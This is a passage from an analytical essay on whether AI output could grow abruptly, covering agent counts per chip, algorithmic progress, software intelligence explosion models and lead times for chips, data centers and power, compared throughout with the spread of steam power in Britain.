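| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million tokens | 2.4 million |
| Calculation in a human brain | 10^15 calculations a second | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI's central estimate from the token methods is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It describes the brain-based figure of 100,000 as around 500 times smaller than its own, but 7 million is only 70 times as large. Only the first two rows of the table are hundreds of times the brain-based figure, at 800 and 240 times.

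The brain-based figure is so low because it assumes that a model needs as much calculation as a brain to do the same work. At 10^15 calculations a second, a brain does about 9 × 10^19 in a day. By the METR measure, GPT-5 does a person's daily work with between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 calculations. The token methods are therefore more realistic for tasks that GPT-5 could already do, but their figures may be too high for future models if these have to be much larger to gain the skills that AI still lacks.

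A year later, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimated how many agents the whole industry could run. Li and Bye started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could equip, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. The result was 33 million to 171 million agents running at the same time on the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, they would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

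The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 11 to 58 times the estimate for frontier models. The choice of model therefore affects the count more than the uncertainty in that estimate does, and the number of copies can change even if the number of chips stays fixed. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year.

The actual number of frontier agents will probably be lower than the estimated 33 million to 171 million. Epoch AI notes that some of the chips in its shipment data are waiting to be installed, some may never be used, and older ones wear out. The estimate also assumes that all the memory goes to agents, whereas OpenAI used more than half of its chips for research and training in 2025. If 44% of the memory went to agents, the range would be 15 million to 75 million. The earlier estimate of 7 million can't be compared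 with this one to measure growth, because it counts human working days at one company, while this one counts sessions everywhere.

### Newer chips and the growth in agent capacity

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At those rates, agent capacity doubles in about five and a half months and computing capacity in just under nine. The figure for agents relies on an index that Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* to compare chips by memory and communication between chips as well as processing speed. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that gains in inference can be much larger than processing speed alone suggests.

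Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows that the average unit of computing capacity could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Most of this improvement came from newer chips. In Solow's terms, that part was embodied in new equipment, so a company that had only H100s got none of it.

Most of the growth in the number of running copies came from manufacturing rather than from the ease of copying software. That manufacturing was very fast by the standards of Britain's Industrial Revolution, when even railway capital per worker took about three years to double during the railway boom.

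### Switching installed chips to a better model

The best argument for a sudden jump is that chips already in place can be switched to new tasks and better models. A railway company could run more trains on its track but could not turn the track into a mill. The same AI chip can be used to write code in the morning, translate contracts in the afternoon and help train a new model overnight. If a developer releases a model that does twice as much useful work on the same hardware, every chip that switches to it immediately doubles its output.

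The chips that trained a model can also run it. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of training text, and generating a token takes two. Chips can therefore generate three times as many tokens as they can train on in the same time, whatever the size of the model. If a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could generate 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 0.9 trillion a day. By the token measures in the table above, that is the daily work of between 110,000 and 3.75 million people. Davidson and Hadshar expect millions of copies as soon as training ends, which is near the top of this range, although a bigger training run would support more. Chips also tend to be less efficient at generating text than at training, which would lower all of these numbers.

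But most of the chips were already busy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting one for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, most likely because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. A chip that switches to a new model stops running the old one, so the gain is only the difference in useful work between the two. If the new model does 20% more useful work per hour, switching every chip adds 20%. Moving chips from research to running the new model adds more at first, but it delays the next model.

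No lab controls most of the chips. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 million to 16 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the running chips, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used 20% to 30%. With the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably still under half. Google owned about a quarter of the AI chips ever sold, but Google DeepMind could not use many of them because Google rented them to other firms or needed them for other work, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

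These shares put a rough limit on what a lab could gain by reassigning chips. In 2025 OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference. If it had stopped all research and training and used every chip to serve users, its inference capacity would have grown to 2.3 times its size. If it had then rented every other working AI chip in the world, capacity would have multiplied by another 7 to 10, reaching roughly 15 to 23 times the original. For comparison, British steam power grew about twelvefold in the forty years from 1830 to 1870. But OpenAI could have made the full gain only once, and only by outbidding every other user of AI chips. Any further growth in hardware would have had to come from new chips.

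At least one AI company has rented chips to a rival on a large scale. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic got a finished data center without building it, but may have paid a large premium. Colossus 1 was only about 2% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

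In future, a company that switches its chips to a new model could be switching a larger share of the world's total. Epoch AI gives a deliberately simple example in which Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. Within five years they would have about 80%. Either company could then immediately run a better model on a large share of the world's chips, but the two would have few other chips left to rent.

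### Copying skills as well as designs

Engine drawings were easy to copy, but it was hard to train mechanics who could build and repair the engines. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States in 1789 having memorized the designs of Arkwright's machines. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island. One emigrant could carry the technology across an ocean, but each additional mill needed more people trained to understand the machines.

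Copying a model's file copies its skills, so a developer has to train them only once. Epoch AI raises the possibility that millions of digital workers could also share what each learns on the job. Most current models don't change their weights while they work, so a developer has to collect these lessons and train a new version on them. The developer can then send that version to every machine it controls within hours.

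This could matter a good deal for growth, because a shortage of skilled mechanics is one of the few possible limits on the supply of steam engines before 1830 that the British figures don't rule out. Copying AI would avoid a similar shortage in the work AI can do. But people still build the data centers, and each electrician and construction worker has to learn the job separately.

### Patents, secret weights and open weights

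Copying a design also required permission. Watt's patent of 1769 would have expired in the 1780s, but in 1775 Parliament extended it to 1800. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mine owners a share of the money they saved on coal and sued imitators. Britain also barred artisans from emigrating until 1824, a law that Slater broke, and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843.

The end of Watt's patent in 1800 allows a rough test of how much such barriers mattered. In Crafts's figures, the growth of steam power hardly changed, going from 4.9% a year in the forty years before to 5.2% in the thirty years after. This suggests that the patent was not the main thing holding steam back, and it fits the view that the running cost of an engine mattered more than the right to build one. The evidence is weak, though, because many of the engines in use before 1800 were Newcomen engines,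 which the patent did not cover.

Leading AI developers keep the weights of their best models secret. In one way this restricts use less than Watt's patent did, because customers can use a model over the internet without having the file, whereas a mill owner needed an engine on the premises. The bigger effect of secrecy is that a model can run only on hardware that its developer or a partner cloud company controls. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough suitable chips can download them and switch to the model the same day. A sudden improvement in an open-weight model could therefore spread to chips that no leading lab owns or rents.

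Open models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. In October 2026, the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The gap may differ for other skills. Still, half a year is a short time for a leading developer to have a capability to itself, compared with the 31 years of Watt's patent.

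Competitors can also copy some of a secret model's skill by distillation, in which they send the model many questions and train their own model to produce similar answers. At GPT-5's price of about $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 4,000 tokens each would cost $40,000, which is very little next to the cost of developing a leading model. But the secret model's developer can block accounts that it suspects of distillation. Distillation transfers less than copying the model's file would, because the new model learns only what the answers demonstrate, and competitors need enough chips to train the new model as well as run it.

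## Software progress on a fixed stock of chips

A company can load a better model onto the chips it already runs, so AI output could keep growing for a while even if nobody built another chip. How far it could grow depends on how quickly algorithms improve and on whether AI systems can speed up that improvement by doing the research themselves.

### How better algorithms reach old chips

"Algorithm" here covers everything involved in training and running a model, from the choice of training data to the program that schedules users' requests. Some improvements reduce the compute needed for inference, for example by getting the same answers from a model that uses half as many parameters for each token. Others reduce the compute needed for training. Researchers found, for example, that removing duplicated text from the training data helps, and that developers had been making models too large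 for the amount of training data they used. Training improvements reach users only with the next model, but neither kind requires new equipment.

Small efficiency gains matter when they apply to many chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. For a company that trains on 500,000 chips, that is equivalent to adding about 5,000 chips.

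Few improvements to steam power could be applied to existing engines. The best known is "McNaughting", a way to add a second, high-pressure cylinder to a beam engine, which the Scottish engineer William McNaught patented in 1845. It saved coal, but every engine needed its own new cylinder, so improving a thousand engines cost about a thousand times as much as improving one. By Crafts's figures, the coal burned per horsepower-hour fell fifteenfold between the Newcomen engines of 1760 and the best engines of the early twentieth century. If AI software improved threefold a year, a middling estimate, it would make a fifteenfold gain in about two and a half years.

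Some software improvements give their full benefit only on newer chips. The H100 has no circuits for the 4-bit arithmetic that newer Nvidia chips support, so storing a model in a 4-bit format saves memory on an H100 but doesn't make the arithmetic faster.

### How fast software has improved

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by tracking how much less compute it takes over time to reach a fixed level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, it halves about every four and a half months.

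Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, instead measured the lowest dollar cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of about 13 a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, for 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

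The dollar figure mixes several things together, and some of them are not software:

- **Cheaper hardware.** Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. Spread over nine years, that is a gain of about 1.5 times a year. Removing it would cut 13 to about 9.
- **Thinner margins.** Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach a score, and by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition and better technology bring the price down.
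- **More spending on training.** A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, or distill a large model into it, and so make inference cheaper. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that a tenfold saving on inference takes roughly ten to a hundred times more training compute. With a fixed stock of chips, somebody has to take that compute from another use.

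In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of algorithms. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year overall. For open-weight models, which rival companies can host and sell, the price fell by a factor of about three a year after removing the gains from hardware. I would put more weight on this figure than on the thirteenfold one when asking what a fixed stock of chips could do, although it comes from a small number of open models over a short period.

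Progress is also uneven. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a much lower rate from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half (a fall of 0.69 log points is a halving). Much of the difference is probably because Roodman followed the cheapest model at each level of performance, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models whose sellers rarely cut prices. Zhu's estimate is also fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes it by 0.49 log points a year.

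Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, raised the number of tokens per task faster than the price of tokens fell. A data center can therefore generate many more tokens than it did a year ago without completing many more tasks, though it may complete them better.

At Anthropic, algorithms seem to have mattered more than compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. As Anthropic's chief science officer, he can see training records that outsiders can't. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's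 Shortform*, the company has since clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining.

Outside estimates of software's role are lower. In the three that Tadepalli collects, software accounts for 40% to 52% of recent capability growth and compute for the rest. Two of them assume that the compute used to train frontier models grew 4.5 times a year. If Anthropic's training compute grew more slowly than that, algorithms would account for more of its gains, so Kaplan's statement is plausible for his own company. Even so, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers use it to find better algorithms.

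Progress may also have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Because these are a new kind of model, the finding isn't evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Even at 2.5 times a year, toward the low end of these estimates, a fixed stock of chips would double its output about every nine months. That is far faster than the five-year doubling that counts as abrupt, but it applies to the output of AI chips, not the whole economy. All these rates also come from a period when research staff and compute were both growing quickly.

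### Why progress needs growing research effort

Tadepalli estimates that the number of research staff at the leading AI companies has multiplied by about 2.4 each year (0.86 log points). At that rate, the companies' cumulative research doubles in just under ten months. If they stopped hiring, the next doubling would take 14 months, the one after that 28, and the third 56. If better algorithms depend on cumulative research, a fixed staff would find them more and more slowly.

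AI systems that do research could make up for the missing growth in human staff. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which leads to better software. If progress keeps accelerating while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed, Forethought calls it a software intelligence explosion. In their Forethought article, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the condition for this as one number, the returns to software research. It measures how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

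Suppose that number is 2, and that AI does nearly all the research. One doubling of cumulative research then makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips do research four times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes half as long. If the number is 0.5, research speeds up by about 1.4 times while the work required still doubles, so progress slows. If the number is 1, research speed and the work required both double, so each doubling takes the same amount of time.

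How far the number is from 1 matters as well as which side it is on. The table shows how long software would take to double ten times, a gain of about a thousandfold, if the first doubling took a year and AI researchers never duplicated each other's work. All the returns except 1, which is included for comparison, come from estimates that Tadepalli collects.

| Returns to software research | Basis | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings take |
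|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 15% longer | 21 years |
| 1 | | The same | 10 years |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's own estimate | 4% shorter | 8.2 years |
| 1.89 | Language models | 28% shorter | 3.5 years |
| 4 | Top of Eth and Davidson's range | 41% shorter | 2.5 years |

At 1.07, an explosion technically occurs, but growth would look steady for many years. Only the higher estimates produce the sudden takeoff that "explosion" suggests.

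### Tadepalli's model

Measuring AI progress with a single number assumes that research is one kind of work, so enough copies of a weak model could replace any scientist. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, considers that implausible, arguing for example that no number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

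The model starts from a law of motion for the level of AI technology, A:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research output and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so with constant research output, A grows by a smaller percentage each year.

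Research requires completing a range of tasks, using a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed stock of chips for running AI researchers, Z. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and people have to do the rest. One unit of compute does ν units of work on a task AI can do, so the chips supply X = νZ of AI labor, which Tadepalli measures in human-researcher equivalents. When A rises by 1%, efficiency ν rises by η% and the human-only share, 1 − α, shrinks by μ%.

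The tasks are complements, so a lot of progress on one only partly makes up for little progress on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the scarcest input limits output. When σ is above one, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for research tasks.

Two ceilings follow:

R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

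The first ceiling on research output is the total supply of human and AI labor. The second is what research could produce if AI labor were unlimited but people still had to do some of the tasks. With σ at 0.61, this ceiling is about 6 times the output of the human researchers alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when AI can do 90%.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both ceilings rise fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli expresses this as two rates of return:

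efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labor doubles when cumulative research doubles once, after allowing for duplicated work. Capability returns are the same measure for the second ceiling.

Both must exceed one. If efficiency improves quickly but capability does not, AI labor becomes abundant, but the tasks that only people can do hold research back. If only capability improves quickly, AI can do almost every task, but the same amount of AI labor is spread over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they let a fixed stock of chips support more AI researchers.

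#### Putting numbers on the returns

Efficiency returns are the yearly growth of efficiency divided by the yearly growth of research effort. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth to get 0.92 log points a year. Dividing this by 0.86, the growth of research staff, gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

Capability is harder to observe because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From 96 tasks with measured human completion times, he estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks. On that estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, and the resulting estimate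 of capability returns is 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its range of plausible values. The 95% interval was 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns. The median capability return was 2.01, lower than the 3.45 produced by his preferred inputs. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span weak and conflicting evidence.

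Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. It alone failed in 37% of draws, while capability alone failed in 7%. This makes the speed of efficiency progress the most important unknown. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

Other measures of progress would give very different answers. This table divides each yearly rate by the same 0.86:

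| Measure of progress | Yearly improvement | Log points | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic changes that help equally at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Quality-adjusted posted prices (Zhu) | 2.1 times | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Pretraining compute for fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Open-model prices without hardware gains (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2 times | 1.17 | 1.36 |
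| Compute for a given capability (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 6 times | 1.79 | 2.1 |
| Cheapest way to reach a score (Roodman) | 13 times | 2.56 | 3.0 |

The rate in the last row is too high for this purpose because it includes changes in hardware and profit margins. The sixfold rate measures compute for training, whereas AI researchers need inference to take less compute. Zhu's rate also includes hardware gains, so the rate from software alone would be lower still.

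The first row is the hardest to reconcile with an explosion on fixed hardware. It comes from a study that retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. Of a total efficiency gain of 6,930 times over eleven years, changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run accounted for a factor of 2,700, and everything else for a factor of about 2.6. Some apparent software progress may therefore have depended on developers buying more chips. But 0.10 is too pessimistic as a forecast, because a fixed stock of chips would still be very large, and innovations that work best at large scale would still work on it.

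Tadepalli's model also leaves out some possibilities that would make an explosion more likely. It assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it doesn't cover fully automated research. An AI that was better than any person at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient at that task.

### Whether research would run short of compute

The biggest omission in Tadepalli's model is the compute that AI researchers would need to test ideas and train new models. The model uses all its chips to run the researchers, but in practice these other uses would compete for the same fixed stock. When Tadepalli counts experimental compute as a research input, his estimate of annual growth in research effort rises from 0.86 to 1.15 log points. He uses 1.15 only as the top of his range, but it would lower the central estimate of efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80.

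Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labor can replace compute. More labor might reduce the need for compute because researchers can design experiments more carefully, discard bad ideas sooner and learn more from small tests. But ideas that work in small models can fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to run tests that use a lot of compute.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If labor and compute are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

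Their other specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

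The difference between the two results matters a great deal if 100 times as much research labor becomes available, which is possible given how many copies existing chips can run. Give labor and compute equal weight, so that

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and set both to 1 at the start. Then multiply labor by 100 and leave compute unchanged:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output | Limit with unlimited labor |
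|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | None |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 0.89 | 7 times | About 270 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| Near 0 | No gain | No gain |

The value of 0.89 comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, which changes how they calculate the price of compute in the first specification. They describe the result as qualitatively similar to 2.58, but it is below one, so compute eventually becomes a limit. Economists often treat one as the dividing line because labor can make up for fixed compute indefinitely only above it. The line is less useful for judging the next few years, because values below it can have very different effects. Research could speed up enormously at 0.89 before it neared the limit, but would stall almost immediately at 0.5.

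Neither main estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second specification, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. The first specification has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the specification were correct.

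Whitfill and Wu agree with Tadepalli that fixed inputs can stop an explosion. They conclude that if the elasticity is below one, a lasting explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, human researchers alone could have set one off, which they find fairly implausible. An explosion might still be possible if AI researchers became much better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

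Large numbers of AI researchers might get in each other's way even with plenty of compute. Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, argues that progress could be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. This corresponds to a low λ in the law of motion. If λ were 0.5, 100 times the research output would speed up progress only tenfold.

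### What the labs report

By late 2026 AI was doing a lot of work inside the labs, but its effect on the pace of progress was hard to see. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more compute and organizational investment.

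The following month, DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two statements differ in emphasis but could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have done much of the work needed to keep progress at its old rate without raising that rate. The October report is better evidence on whether progress has accelerated, because it refers to a measured trend.

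Evidence from other labs is thinner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from earlier that year, estimates that AI was making research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026.

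A speed-up of that size can't settle the argument about compute. In the equal-weight example, 1.6 times the labor raises research output by 28% at an elasticity of 2 and by 23% at 0.5, a difference too small to detect in a lab's rate of progress. With ten times the labor, output would be 4.3 times as high at an elasticity of 2 but only 1.8 times as high at 0.5.

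## How long chips, data centers and power take to build

A large data center takes around two years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has still doubled about every nine months since 2024. Steam power never grew nearly that fast, even though a steam engine took only months to make.

### From the chip factory to the running server

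AI chips come from fabs, factories that print circuits onto silicon wafers. An owner can raise a fab's output by adding tools, most importantly the printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines and that the whole upgrade takes about two years, because the fab must also install the tools and learn to use them without spoiling too many chips. A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years. Construction takes about three years at the Arizona site of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and permits and preparation can account for the rest.

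Each processor also needs fast memory beside it. According to Epoch AI, the supply of high-bandwidth memory and packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one unit) limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the supply of processors did. The Federal Reserve (2026) also describes this memory as an emerging constraint. High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM, and two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's DRAM. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63%. A new memory fab takes roughly two years if the site is ready. SK Hynix decided in April 2024 to build one called M15X and planned to finish the building in November 2025, then begin volume production.

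The chips then need a building with power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a typical data center project takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the US, 22 in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. "Approval" means that the developer already has the main permits and knows where the power will come from, so these figures exclude the search for a site. They also exclude the year or so between switching on the first chips and running at full capacity.

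Most data center developers want a grid connection, but grids have little spare capacity. In the United States, new power plants of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months in 2024 to get a connection request approved, and then took another 35 months to start commercial operation. Large transformers, which change the voltage of the current, now take more than two years on average to arrive, and sometimes five, compared with one year before the pandemic. Some developers instead generate power on site with gas turbines. Smaller turbines arrive sooner than large ones, whose makers had by late 2025 sold most of their output for about the next three years.

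| Link in the chain | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|
| Chips ordered from an existing production line | 6 months |
| New tools in an existing fab | 2 years |
| New memory fab on a prepared site | 2 years |
| New leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |
| US data center, from approval to first operation | 2 years |
| Large transformer | Over 2 years, up to 5 |
| Large gas turbine | 3 years or more |
| New US power plant, from grid request to operation | 5 years |

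A developer can order transformers while the foundations are going in, and somebody else has usually expanded the fab already, so one more data center takes about two years rather than the sum of all these times. But if developers together want more chips than existing fabs can make, even with new tools, they have to wait for new fabs.

### Satellite-based build times and the Colossus exception

The largest data centers now need a gigawatt of power, about the output of a typical nuclear plant. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used satellite images and permits to time the largest US projects. These took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power, including cooling. Some of the end dates were projections, and the one-year figure came from xAI's own plan for Colossus 2, its second data center in Memphis.

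xAI had built the first Colossus, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI cites it as a reason to think that lead times could shrink, but xAI did not put up the building. It moved into a disused appliance factory and ran mobile gas turbines on the site, so it did not have to wait for a full grid connection. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. Colossus was therefore a fast fit-out of an existing building. It says little about how quickly a company can build from bare ground, and there are only so many empty factories with enough power nearby.

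xAI used a similar method for Colossus 2. It bought a warehouse of a million square feet in March 2025 and had about 200 megawatts of cooling in place by late August, according to SemiAnalysis. To get power, it acquired energy infrastructure across the state line in Mississippi, which CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* describes as a way around permitting rules that drew a regulatory backlash. xAI planned to reach a gigawatt in 12 months. In April 2026, after 13 months, the site had only about half of the computing capacity that Epoch AI projected for July, so it probably reached a gigawatt a few months late.

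Other projects slipped as well. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass a gigawatt of total power between January and July 2026. In late November 2026, two of them still seemed to fall short. Epoch AI estimated that Microsoft's site near Atlanta had 636 megawatts for its computers and Meta's Prometheus had 676. It usually adds about 20% for cooling and other overhead at the biggest technology companies' sites, which would leave both below a gigawatt. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4, and Epoch AI had called the Microsoft site borderline. Still, delays of several months seem normal even for the richest builders.

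### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI argued that lead times grow with the size of an investment and would therefore slow the growth of compute. An AI company that needs less than $30 million worth of compute can rent it almost immediately. For up to about $1 billion, it can buy chips and wait half a year. At $3 billion it needs a new data center, which takes one to two years to build, and at $10 billion to $30 billion it needs a very large data center or a power plant, which takes two to three years. At $300 billion, it needs new fabs to be built. The wait grows by four or five years between $30 million and $300 billion, or about a year for each tenfold increase in investment.

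At the time, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to delay this until around 2035, which would mean average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

The longer waits alone would account for less than two years of the five-year delay. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or about 1.8 tenfold steps, and each step would add a year. The delays accumulate because Epoch AI expects investors to see what each stage earns once it is in use before they pay for the next. The forecast depends on investors' caution at least as much as on slow construction.

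Epoch AI also gave reasons the effect could be smaller. Investors might learn to judge returns before deployment, developers could start on permits before they had the money, and a government could pay for a crash program. Each tenfold step might add as little as four months, though Epoch AI was still confident about the direction of the effect.

### The forecast against the 2026 figures

So far, AI companies' spending has been growing faster. According to Epoch AI, compute spending has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a reported $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. If OpenAI's compute spending kept tripling each year from $15 billion in 2025, it would reach a trillion dollars in 2029, slightly earlier than Epoch AI projects if there are no delays.

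This counts against the forecast, but it doesn't directly measure how fast companies can build, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute and can take over chips that other companies were using, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled.

Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions of new capacity grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. This slowdown is only weak support for the forecast, because most of it came before Epoch AI made the forecast and followed a surge in orders after the release of ChatGPT. The growth rate has since been fairly steady. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales figures.

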